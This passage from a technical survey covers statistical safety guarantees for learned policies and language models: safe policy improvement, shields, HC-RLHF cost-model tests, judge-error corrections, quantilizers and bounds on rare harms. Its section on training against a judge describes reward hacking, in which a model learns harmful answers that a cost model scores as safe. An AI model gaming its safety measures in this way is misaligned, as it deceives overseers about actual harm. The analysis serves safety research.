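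The slack may also be large compared with the harm itself. If the second signal is −1 for a severe bleed and 0 otherwise, v_max is 1, and the same budget permits two more severe bleeds per 100 patients. In the earlier example, severe bleeds could rise from 4.4 to 6.4 per 100 patients without violating the guarantee.

This translation is possible because the sepsis return measures only survival. With a mixed reward like the one in the vasopressin study, a given slack could represent many deaths or none.

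### The proof inherits a gap

Satija and colleagues obtain their bound by applying a theorem from *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* to each signal. Scholl and colleagues questioned that theorem's use of Hoeffding's inequality. Multi-objective SPIBB also takes the action values in its conditions from the estimated model, so its guarantee has the same gap. The bound may still be true, but the published argument doesn't prove it.

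Their repair, which replaces the model's values with averages of recorded returns, also works for several signals if the hospital applies it to each one and divides δ among them. The repaired bound uses the largest possible return instead of v_max. For survival in the sepsis study, both are 100, so the calculations above don't change.

### Keeping the risk below a fixed limit

Matching the doctors on harm isn't enough if the doctors themselves cause too much of it. The shield that Galesloot and colleagues developed uses a fixed limit instead. The user specifies which states are unsafe, which states are the goal, and which transitions are possible. The method then takes four steps:

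1. For each possible transition, calculate an interval that contains its true probability. All the intervals are correct together with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For each action in each state, calculate the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state, assuming the least favourable probabilities in the intervals and the safest possible decisions afterwards.
3. Remove every action for which this probability is not above 1 − θ, where θ is the risk limit.
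4. Remove the same actions from the doctors' policy, share their probability equally among the remaining actions, and run SPIBB with this *shielded baseline*.

The certificate applies to individual actions, not to the policy's total risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield permits leaves open some way of continuing whose risk is at most θ, but the policy doesn't have to continue that way. Suppose a patient can go home safely on any day, or stay and receive a drug that causes organ failure in 10% of cases and otherwise changes nothing. With enough records and θ = 0.2, the shield permits the drug because the patient could go home the next day. It permits the drug again on each later day for the same reason, so a policy that gives it for ten days causes organ failure in 65% of patients. Galesloot and colleagues state that the shield ignores past risk, a simplification that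 keeps the calculation manageable.

The guarantee of improvement also changes, because SPIBB compares the new policy with the shielded baseline, which may perform worse than the doctors. Suppose a treatment has 20 records and never led to an unsafe state. If δ = 0.1 covers 100 possible transitions, the treatment's risk could still be as high as 44%, so a shield with θ = 0.2 removes the treatment. If it was the doctors' best treatment, the new policy can improve on the shielded baseline and still perform worse than the doctors. Harm can also increase, since θ = 0.2 allows a policy with a 20% risk even if the doctors' risk is 2%.

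There may be states where no action passes. The theorem assumes this never happens, but when it does in practice, the method permits the actions closest to the limit.

Galesloot and colleagues ran shielded and unshielded methods 1,000 times on four simulated problems. Shielding generally improved both the average and the worst 1% of runs, especially with small datasets. In a maze with two moving ghosts, even the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run. On a frozen lake with holes in the ice, the shielded methods learned from small datasets to avoid the holes but never reached the goal. The researchers judged safety by the return, since unsafe states had negative rewards. A negative return shows that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a policy with a positive return may enter them too.

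### Certifying the records instead of the policy

Another way to reduce harm is to imitate only the safe part of the records. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) selects trajectories that appear safe, then trains a policy to reproduce the decisions recorded in them, a method called *behavior cloning*. The certificate covers the selected data. A trajectory is unsafe if its total cost exceeds a fixed budget, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the method does not certify a selection in which more than a share α of the trajectories are unsafe.

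A program first learns from comparisons of short clips to give each trajectory a safety score. Someone then checks 200 randomly chosen trajectories and records whether each exceeded the budget. The method starts with the 15% of trajectories with the highest scores, which should include about 30 of the 200 checked. With α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, this group passes if at most four of the 30 exceeded the budget. The method then tests larger and larger groups and stops at the first failure.

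Testing many groups does not raise the error rate here. Because the method tests groups in this fixed order, it can certify a bad group only if the first bad group passes by luck, which happens with probability at most δ. In simulations of 14 tasks, with 2,000 draws per setting, the rate of false certificates never exceeded 7.8%.

Certificates can be unreliable even when the method rarely issues them. On one robot task, it issued certificates in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of them were wrong. A procedure that usually outputs No Solution Found and otherwise returns a bad policy has the same problem.

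On 15 simulated robot tasks, the method certified a selection for four at α = 0.25. For the other 11, it reported no certificate and cloned a small, high-scoring selection. The average cost of the cloned policies was within the budget on 12 of the 15 tasks. The certified selections also helped a stronger method. When Haroon and Fleming retrained it on them, all 36 runs across the four tasks stayed within the budget.

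But safe data does not guarantee a safe policy. In a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the cloned policy had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. Even policies trained only on trajectories within the budget exceeded it on three of the 15 tasks. Small imitation errors can lead a policy into situations that the selected trajectories don't cover.

The certificate also doesn't compare the new policy with the human on either cost or reward. In one navigation task, the policy cloned from all the records had a reward of 17.5 and a cost of 37, while the policy cloned from the certified selection had a reward of 7.2 and a cost of 8.7. Haroon and Fleming checked policies directly by running them in the simulator. Across the 15 tasks, they estimated that the probability of exceeding the budget was 22% with the selected data and 63% with all the records.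 A hospital would have to treat patients under the new policy to make the same check.

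## Certifying a language model against a learned measure of harm

A hospital can record a severe bleed directly, but nothing in a language model's output marks an answer as harmful. Developers therefore train a second model on people's judgments to estimate harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) combines such an estimate with the held-out test. Its method is called High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models to give answers that people prefer.

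### Separate judgments of help and harm

HC-RLHF builds on the method in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). People see two answers to the same user message, or *prompt*, and judge separately which is more helpful and which is more harmful. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal and also more harmful. Raters agreed with each other 62% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, compared with 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety when they judged the two separately.

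The helpfulness judgments train a *reward model* and the harm judgments train a *cost model*, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score C(x,y). The cost model assumes that people will call answer y₁ more harmful than y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−[C(x,y₁) − C(x,y₂)]).

If y₁ scores 1.5 points higher, the probability is 82%. Safe RLHF then trains the language model to earn a high average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. Training puts more weight on cost when the average cost is above the limit and less when it is below.

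Dai and colleagues used Safe RLHF to train a model in three rounds. From the second round on, they added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that human raters labelled harmful fell from 53% to 2.45%. Safe RLHF doesn't bound the probability that the finished model exceeds the cost limit, but HC-RLHF does.

### The safety test

HC-RLHF sets aside some prompts for a test and uses the rest for training. The candidate then answers the m test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers. The method returns the candidate if

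U = C̄ + t × s/√m ≤ τ.

C̄ is the average score, s the standard deviation of the scores, and τ the user's cost limit. As in the earlier t-test, t depends on the failure probability δ. Otherwise the method outputs No Solution Found. (The published algorithm compares the bound with 0 instead of τ, which is correct only for τ = 0.)

Chittepu and colleagues used 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, so t is 1.28. Suppose the average score is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 8. The margin is 1.28 × 8/√4,000 = 0.16, so U is −0.3 + 0.16 = −0.14. This is below τ = 0, so the candidate passes. With only 100 prompts, the margin would be 1.03 and the candidate would fail.

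To make the candidate likely to pass the test, HC-RLHF trains it under a stricter limit, C̄ + K × s ≤ τ. The factor K allows for the small batches used in training and the many versions of the model compared during training. With the paper's settings and 128 answers per batch, K is about 0.5, so the training margin K × s is about 4, roughly 25 times the margin in the test.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't assume normality, as the t-test does, but it requires bounded scores, and a neural network's output isn't naturally bounded. If the developer restricts the scores to between −50 and 50, the margin with 4,000 prompts is 1.7, about ten times as wide as the t-test's.

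### Results for three small models

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, but measured the failure rate only for Qwen2-1.5B. In 30 trials with resampled datasets of 1,000 prompts, HC-RLHF never returned a model above the cost limit and never output No Solution Found. If the trials were independent, this result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. But since every candidate was within the cost limit, the trials didn't show whether the safety test would reject one that exceeded it.

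For Llama-3.2-3B, the researchers ran one trial at each of five limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, −9 and −12. One trial per limit gives little evidence about failure rates, as they acknowledge. They ran neither experiment on Qwen2.5-3B. In both experiments, "unsafe" meant that the average score from the cost model, not from people, was above the limit.

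They also asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare answers from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to 100 new prompts:

| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

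The paper reports a similar trend for Qwen2-1.5B without giving the figures. The leads in helpfulness are unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were used. The leads in harmlessness are less certain, since two equally harmless models would show gaps at least this large about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen.

### What changes outside the hospital

This test is much easier to run than a hospital's because the candidate can answer the test prompts itself, without anyone having to act on the answers. The developer therefore doesn't need importance sampling or an old policy's probabilities. Avoiding importance sampling is a great advantage, because a language model writes an answer in hundreds of small steps, far too many for importance weights to be reliable.

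The advantage shrinks in longer conversations. A user's second message depends on the first answer, so recorded conversations show how users responded to a different model. The developer would need to collect new conversations with real or simulated users, or go back to importance sampling. HC-RLHF, like Safe RLHF, treats each prompt and answer as a complete episode.

No Solution Found is also less reassuring here than in a hospital, where doctors would continue to make the decisions. Chittepu and colleagues count this output as safe by definition and suggest the developer could return to the base model. But the base model may also exceed the limit on measured harm. The model that Dai and colleagues started with gave harmful answers to more than half of their evaluation prompts.

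The biggest difference is that HC-RLHF compares the candidate with a fixed limit, not with what people do, and it isn't clear what that limit means. People only compare answers to the same prompt, so their comparisons determine only the differences between those answers' scores. Adding a number to every score, even a different number for each prompt, would leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Safe RLHF gives zero a meaning by also asking people whether each answer is safe and training the cost model to give safe answers negative scores and harmful ones positive scores.

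HC-RLHF leaves out these safety labels, so its training data doesn't set zero as the boundary between safe and harmful. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also trained a cost model on comparisons alone and found that the starting model's answers had an average cost of about zero. With that cost model, a certificate at τ = 0 would mean roughly that the new model is no more harmful on average than the starting model.

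### Comparing the model with people

A developer can turn the safety test into a no-worse-than-human test by collecting a human answer hᵢ and a model answer yᵢ to each test prompt xᵢ. The difference in cost is

Dᵢ = C(xᵢ, yᵢ) − C(xᵢ, hᵢ),

and the model passes if

D̄ + t × s_D/√m ≤ ζ,

where D̄ and s_D are the average and standard deviation of the differences, and ζ is the slack, now in units of cost. This also solves the problem of the arbitrary zero, because any number added to all the scores for a prompt cancels in the difference.

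Pairing also reduces the noise, because a prompt that invites harmful answers tends to raise both scores. Suppose the scores of the model's answers and the human answers each have a standard deviation of 8 and a correlation of 0.8. Their difference then has a standard deviation of 5.1. With 1,000 prompts, δ = 0.1 and an average difference of −0.3, the upper bound is −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the model passes even if no slack is allowed. If the model and the people had answered different prompts, the margin would be 0.46 instead of 0.2, and the model would fail. Matching the precision of the paired test would then require five times as many prompts.

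If the harm measure labels each answer either safe or harmful, only prompts where the two answers get different labels affect the average difference in harm. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) uses a test based on such pairs to compare language models, because it has more statistical power than an unpaired test.

The human answers have to come from the people whose work the model would take over, answering under their usual conditions. If five people write all 1,000 answers, the result mostly describes those five, and the formula overstates how much is known about everyone else. The cost model must also score human and model answers by the same standard. If it was trained only on text written by language models, it may score human writing inaccurately, and that error doesn't cancel when the two sets of scores are compared.

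A language model can fail a no-worse-than-human test even when a study finds no reliable human advantage. *MedConceal* (2026) compared clinicians with AI systems on the same cases, including how often they brought out a patient's hidden concern. The clinicians' rate was 0.487, against 0.437 for an AI system allowed 20 turns of conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the clinicians' lead ran from −0.027 to 0.127, so the paper reports no reliable human advantage. But the interval includes leads as large as 0.127, so the AI system would pass at this confidence level only if the slack were at least that large.

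*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* also replaces the fixed limit with a comparison. Its method, RAD, trains a model to exceed each harm score less often than the starting model does, not just to lower the average score. The comparison could use human answers instead of the starting model's. However, the training constraint counts improvements at some score levels without subtracting deterioration at others, and RAD has no held-out safety test, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on the probability of failure.

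### When the cost model is wrong

The certificate covers the cost model's scores, while the developer cares about harm. In symbols,

average harm = average score + average error of the cost model,

and the safety test bounds only the average score. New prompts don't help, because the same cost model scores the answers in training and in the test. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) makes this distinction explicit by assuming an unknown true cost behind people's judgments and treating the cost model as an estimate of it.

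Dai and colleagues' cost models picked the answer that people found more harmful in 70% to 76% of pairs, and correctly classified answers as safe or harmful in 85% to 96% of cases. Human judgments vary too, and images make this worse. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that raters focus on different parts of an image and interpret it differently. Their paper, *Safe RLHF-V*, introduced grades of harm (minor, moderate and severe) to make the labels more consistent.

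Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) that learning from comparisons itself introduces error. Five answers to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels. If all five answers are safe, the comparisons still push the least safe one towards a higher cost, and this push can outweigh its safety label. The paper also reports that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. For example, the model rated as unsafe an answer that only told a novelist to call a locksmith.

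Their alternative learns from safety labels alone and agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time. It also replaces the changing weight on cost with a fixed penalty, and they prove that a large enough penalty keeps the average cost close to the limit if training finds the best possible policy. The proof concerns the average score from a learned model and gives no failure probability, so "certifiable" means something weaker here than in HC-RLHF.

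### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

When each answer is either safe or harmful, people can check a sample and measure how often an automated judge is wrong. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the result into the safety test. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. If a share α of all answers is harmful, the judge flags on average

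α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

The test requires the flagged share to be below α′ by a margin that allows for sampling error, including the error in the estimates of TPR and FPR.

Suppose the limit is 5% harmful answers. People label 500 of the model's answers, 25 of them as harmful, and the judge labels another 10,000. If the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 1% of safe ones, α′ is 5.45%. With a 5% error rate, the model passes if the judge flags less than 4.5% of its answers, which corresponds to a true harm rate of 3.9%. A test using only the 500 human labels would require an observed harm rate below 3.4%, so the judge helps. But if the judge flags 5% of safe answers, the model passes only if its true harm rate is below about 3.0%, and the developer would do better to use the human labels alone.

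Feng and colleagues tested this on answers from the language model Alpaca-7B and found that a reliable judge made the test considerably more powerful. They describe the error control as valid for finite samples, but their theorem adds error terms that disappear only as the datasets grow. They warn that the approximation may be less precise when failures are rare.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) instead certify the judge without a separate validation set. They adapt an existing safety judge slightly and count the bits needed to describe the change. If the description is short, the judge can't have memorised many of the training labels, so its error on new answers can't be much higher than on the training data. For one judge, they reduced the description from 576 bits to 80. If a judge errs on 10% of 10,000 training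 examples, their formula gives an upper bound on its true error of about 21% with 576 bits and 14% with 80.

The developer can add this bound to the flagged share. If the judge flags 1% of answers, at most 15% are harmful. The certificate can fail with probability 5%, which adds to the failure probability of the safety test. The certificate holds only for one fixed language model, one way of generating answers and one distribution of prompts. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) changes the balance between reward and cost while the model generates answers, so each new setting would need its own certificate.

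### Training against the judge

A cost model that is accurate before training may become inaccurate afterwards, because training changes the answers it scores. Suppose 2% of the starting model's answers are harmful but get a low predicted cost and a high reward. The cost model is wrong about only those 2%. But training makes answers with a low predicted cost and a high reward more common, so their share could rise towards 100%. The average predicted cost would fall while the answers became more harmful, and a larger test would only give a more precise bound on predicted cost, not on actual harm.

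Researchers have studied this effect mostly for reward models. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gap between learned and true reward grows predictably as optimization continues. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this growth, but each round helps less. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the problem for rewards and penalize the language model for moving far from the starting model. Their stricter training limit may work against this penalty, because it pushes the model further towards answers with very low scores, including answers scored low by mistake.

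The corrections in the previous section also fail if people measure the judge's accuracy only on the starting model's answers. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from the starting model but only 40% of those from the trained model, because training has taught the model to produce harmful answers that the judge misses. If 8% of the trained model's answers are harmful, the judge flags about 4.1% of all its answers. That is below the 4.5% threshold calculated earlier, so the model passes even though its true rate of harm exceeds the 5% limit.

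People therefore need to label answers from the finished candidate, and those labels must not be used to train it. Dai and colleagues had people label their final model's answers, so the drop from 53% to 2.45% doesn't depend on the cost model being right. For HC-RLHF, the only check that doesn't use the cost model is the comparison by GPT-4o-mini, which showed a modest and uncertain gain in harmlessness.

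### When the prompts change

HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts that were rare in training may become common and that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. They leave this problem to future work.

Suppose a model's average harm score is −5 on ordinary prompts and +10 on prompts designed to provoke harm. If 5% of the test prompts are designed to provoke harm, the model's average is −4.25, well below a limit of 0. If their share rises to 40% after release, the average becomes +1, which is above the limit even though the model hasn't changed and the test was statistically valid.

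On prompts like those used in training, the cost model rated 97% of answers from one version of RAD as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The researchers also compared the two methods on new prompts from HarmBench, a collection designed to provoke harm, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o-mini preferred RAD's answer in 29% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 25%, and called the rest ties. This gap was smaller than the variation between training runs. Since both the prompts and the judge had changed, the result doesn't show which of them reduced RAD's advantage.

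One partial remedy is to test each kind of prompt separately and accept the model only if it passes every test. The average measured harm then stays within the limit for any mix of those kinds. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt, a probability that doesn't depend on how often users send that prompt. Neither approach covers a kind of attack that nobody has thought to include in the test.

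## What a guarantee on averages leaves out: unnamed, rare and unevenly distributed harm

A safety test covers only the harms that someone thought to record, and it averages them over everyone the policy affects. A new policy can therefore pass even if it causes more unrecorded harm than the human policy did, or more of a harm too rare to show up in the test. It can also pass if it keeps the average the same but harms different people.

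### A side effect that nobody recorded

Suppose doctors treat an infection with antibiotic A in 90% of patients and with antibiotic B in 10%. With A, 60% of patients survive to discharge, and with B, 70% do. B also damages the hearing of 2% of patients and A that of 0.1%, but the damage appears months later and never enters the hospital's records. Under the doctors, the rate of hearing damage is

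0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%.

A learner with enough records gives everyone B. Survival rises from 61% to 70%, so the guarantee on return holds by a wide margin. Hearing damage rises to 2%, almost seven times the old rate. A separate constraint on hearing damage would have prevented this, but only if someone had known to measure it. More data doesn't help either, because SPIBB would have kept B at 10% with few records of B and switches everyone to B only once the records are plentiful.

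The hospital can still limit a harm it has never measured. Let h(a) be the average harm from action a, which is never negative, and let M be the largest ratio π_new(a)/π_b(a) for any action. Then

Σ_a π_new(a) h(a) = Σ_a [π_new(a)/π_b(a)] × π_b(a) h(a) ≤ M × Σ_a π_b(a) h(a).

For a single decision, the new policy therefore causes at most M times as much harm as the doctors did. In the example, M is 1/0.1 = 10, so hearing damage could rise to at most 2.9%. The derivation uses no information about h, so the limit applies to every harm, including those nobody has thought of. It does assume that the doctors did not choose using unrecorded information, because if they did, the true ratio could be higher for some patients. If the new policy uses an action that the doctors never took, M is infinite and there is no limit.

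M can equal 1 only if the two policies are identical. An exact copy of the doctors' policy leaves the probability of every event unchanged, whether or not anyone records that event. Safe policy improvement limits only the fall in the return and treats all policies with the same return as equally good, so the probabilities of individual events can change.

Some of the methods described earlier limit M as a side effect. SPIBB keeps the ratio at 1 for actions with too few records, but sets no cap for the others. In the example with four treatments, it raised the probability of one from 0.30 to 0.95, a ratio of 3.2. Delgrange and colleagues allow each probability to rise by at most a factor C. With C = 1.5, use of antibiotic B could rise from 10% to 15% of patients, and hearing damage from 0.29% to 0.39%.

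The ratios multiply across decisions, as importance weights do. If each of 120 hourly decisions has a ratio of up to 1.1, the limit on harm over the whole stay is about 93,000 times the doctors' rate. To keep the total factor below 2, each ratio would have to stay below 1.006.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer*, a method of choosing actions that caps M. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q of some distribution, for example the actions a human is likely to take. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of what the human does. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so in this example the expected cost is at most ten times the human's, however cost is defined.

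The table applies this to the two antibiotics.

| q | Patients given B | Survival | Hearing damage | Limit on hearing damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the doctors) | 10% | 61% | 0.29% | 0.29% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 62% | 0.48% | 0.58% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 64% | 0.86% | 1.16% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 70% | 2.00% | 2.90% |

With this protection, the policy at q = 0.5 gains only one of the nine percentage points of survival available. No other method with the same protection could do better. To limit every possible harm to 1/q times the doctors' level, including a harm that only one action causes, a policy has to keep every ratio at or below 1/q. A policy gets the highest return under that condition by raising the best actions to the cap first, as a quantilizer does.

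The cap is useful only for harms that the doctors rarely cause. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits performance into the reward the designer wrote down and an implicit reward the designer left out. Suppose the human's average implicit reward is at least −k. If the implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer's average implicit reward is at least −k/q. But if some human habits also do unrecorded good, worth up to c, that lower bound drops by a further c(1 − q)/q.

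Suppose 90% of the doctors' decisions each do unrecorded good worth 1 point, and the other 10% each do unrecorded harm worth 9 points. The average is zero, so the doctors seem harmless. If the harmful decisions have the highest recorded return, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 selects exactly those and loses 9 points per patient. Carey proves that if the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, exact copying is the only strategy with any guarantee.

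Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with a deliberately misleading reward. In one, a simulated one-legged robot is supposed to hop forward but earns its reward for leaning forward, and a program that maximised this reward leaned until it fell over. In all three games, quantilizers achieved more of the true goal than programs that maximised the reward. The strictest quantilizer (q = 0.01) also did much better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on Mountain Car and a pinball game. The theory predicted the clearest benefit in pinball, the only one of the three games where the implicit reward could not be positive. Each result comes from five training runs, and the programs only approximated quantilizers because they learned from a sample of human games.

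Carey's quantilizers imitated the human games with the highest scores. In a hospital, the patients with the highest returns include many who were lucky or less ill to begin with, so copying their treatment would not reliably select the best decisions. A quantilizer there has to rank actions by their expected return, which brings back all the estimation problems of the earlier sections.

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the limits on harm multiply across decisions. With q = 0.5 at each of ten decisions, the overall limit is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the human's level. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm that computes the policy in polynomial time, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization.

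One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. A rough substitute for language models needs no training. A program can draw N answers from a model that imitates people and return the one with the highest score. It can return an answer only if at least one of the N draws produced it, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as in a single draw. Average harm is therefore at most N times the imitating model's, which protects people only if the model imitates them accurately.

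### Copying with the doctor on call

Exact copying is hard to learn from records alone, because small errors can build up. The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) asks the human when it is unsure. It keeps a set of models that could each explain the human's past choices. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and hands the decision to the human with the remaining probability.

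Suppose one model predicts that the doctor will start vasopressin with probability 0.5, and another predicts 0.3. The imitator starts it with probability 0.3, withholds it with probability 0.5, and asks the doctor with probability 0.2. If the first model is right, patients get vasopressin with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4, including the cases where the doctor is asked, and go without it with probability 0.6. The largest ratio of these probabilities to the doctor's own is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. In general, this ratio is at most 1 plus the probability of asking, as long as the true model is in the set. As the imitator learns and asks less often, the ratio approaches 1.

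Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be unlikely with the human in control, its probability with the imitator in control is bounded, even if nobody has named the event and the environment never resets. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurants for three clients who would quit if the recommendations clearly differed from what they wanted. It asked the human about 487 times in 32,768 time steps, or for about 4% of the recommendations. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

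The guarantee requires that the human's true policy be among the program's initial models and that the human remain available to answer queries. This is therefore not an offline method, since it can't run on a fixed archive alone. It protects against unnamed harm by imitating the human rather than improving on their performance.

### Harms too rare to count

If a policy harms a share p of patients, the chance that n independent patients are all unharmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no harm is observed, setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. To certify a rate below 1 in 10,000, a hospital therefore needs about 30,000 patients without a case of harm, or about 47,000 if one case occurs.

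Even a good policy can fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, the chance of seeing no case among 30,000 patients is 22%. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is still only 74%.

These numbers apply only if the patients were treated under the new policy. In the doctors' records, the hospital can count only patients whose doctors happened to make the same choices as that policy. If doctors gave the proposed drug to 10% of patients at random, the hospital would need 300,000 records. For one candidate policy in the section on held-out tests, doctors made the same choices for a whole stay only once in 471 cases, so certifying a rate of 1 in 10,000 for that candidate would take about 14 million stays.

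Comparing the new policy with the doctors takes more data than checking a fixed limit, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the true rate of harm is 1 in 10,000 patients under both, and the hospital wants to show with 95% confidence that the new policy's rate exceeds the doctors' by at most 1 in 10,000. It would need roughly 124,000 patients under each policy for an 80% chance of success. A guarantee on average return would not rule out even a much larger increase. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the guarantee allows the average to fall by 0.02, the rate of a fatal complication could rise from 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100 without violating it.

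The ratio bound requires no new trials, because it limits how much more often a harm can occur under the new policy than under the doctors. Suppose doctors have treated 300,000 patients without a case of the harm, so their rate is below 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. A policy that at most doubles the probability of any action then has a rate below 1 in 50,000. This holds for one decision, or for a sequence if the product of the ratios stays below 2.

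Another option is to count a warning sign that is more common than the harm itself. Suppose 1 in 100 patients with a dangerously high drug level suffers organ damage, and nobody else does. Then finding no high levels among about 300 patients is enough to certify a damage rate below 1 in 10,000. But the new policy may cause organ damage in some other way, which would make the warning sign as misleading as a cost model that no longer matches real harm.

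### Bounding the worst outcomes

A policy can raise the average while making the worst outcomes worse. Suppose each patient's health a year after treatment gets a score from 0 to 1. Treatment X gives everyone 0.70. Treatment Y gives 98% of patients 0.72 and the other 2% a score of 0. Y has the higher average, 0.706, so a guarantee on average return allows the switch from X to Y.

The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, shows the difference. An earlier section used it for the worst runs of a learning method, but here it is the average over the worst-off patients under a single policy. For the worst-off 5% of patients, CVaR is 0.70 with X and (0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 0.72)/0.05 = 0.43 with Y.

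Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to bound this number, and almost any other property of the returns, from old records. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose several return levels. For each level ν, estimate the share of patients at or below it under the new policy. The estimate is the average of wᵢ × 1(Rᵢ ≤ ν), where wᵢ is the importance weight and the second factor is 1 if the patient's return Rᵢ is at most ν and 0 otherwise.
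2. Calculate upper and lower confidence bounds on each share, and divide δ among the levels. The share can only grow as ν rises, so the bounds at the chosen levels also limit the share at all levels in between.
3. Among all the distributions that fit within these limits, find the one with the lowest CVaR. That value is the lower bound.

One set of limits gives bounds on the mean, median, variance and CVaR that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A hospital could therefore also require, in the held-out test, that the lower bound on the candidate's CVaR be at least the upper bound on the doctors'.

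Bounding the CVaR tightly takes more data than bounding the average. Suppose 10,000 patients received Y, so all the weights are 1, and 2% of them scored 0. By Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05, the true share scoring below 0.72 could be as high as 3.2%. In the worst case, all of these patients score 0. The lower bound on the average is then 0.70, close to the true 0.706, but the lower bound on the CVaR is 0.26, well below the true 0.43. With 1,000 patients, the bound on the average is 0.68, but the bound on the CVaR is 0, which holds for any policy.

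Chandak and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations that included a model of diabetes treatment. Bounds on the CVaR and the variance needed more data than bounds on the median. Bootstrap bounds were much tighter but had no strict guarantee. Their method relies on importance sampling, so it has the same requirements as the held-out test and the same problem with long sequences of decisions.

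The method can allow for a changing population if the user can specify a limit, ε, on how much the share of people at or below any return level may shift. It then widens every bound by ε. This is reasonable for a median, but with ε = 0.01 a hospital can no longer certify anything about a harm that affects 1 patient in 10,000.

Some learning methods try to improve the worst outcomes from the start. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) maximises a fixed quantile of the return instead of its average, but a quantile does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. In the example, the 5% quantile is 0.72 for Y and 0.70 for X, so maximising it would select Y, even though 2% of patients score 0 under Y. The CVaR for the same 5% favours X.

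### Who is worse off?

Suppose 60% of patients survive with the old treatment and 62% with the new one. The new treatment may save 2% of patients and harm nobody, or it may save 40% and kill another 38% who would have lived. A hospital can't tell which, even with a randomised trial, because it never sees the same patient under both treatments.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest possible limits on the *fraction negatively affected*, the share of people who would do well under the old treatment and badly under the new one. Let μ₀(x) and μ₁(x) be the survival rates under the old and new treatment among patients with recorded features x. The fraction lies between

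average of max(0, μ₀(x) − μ₁(x)) and average of min(μ₀(x), 1 − μ₁(x)).

The lower limit counts only the net loss in groups that do worse on average. The upper limit holds because a harmed patient must survive under the old treatment and die under the new one. If the hospital knows nothing about its patients, the limits in the example are 0% and 38%.

Recorded features such as age narrow the possible range for the share of patients harmed. Suppose half the patients are young, and a new treatment raises their survival from 80% to 90% but lowers survival among older patients from 40% to 34%. Overall survival rises from 60% to 62%, but between 3% and 25% of all patients die who would have lived under the existing treatment. If only the young get the new treatment, overall survival rises to 65% and the range falls to between 0% and 5%.

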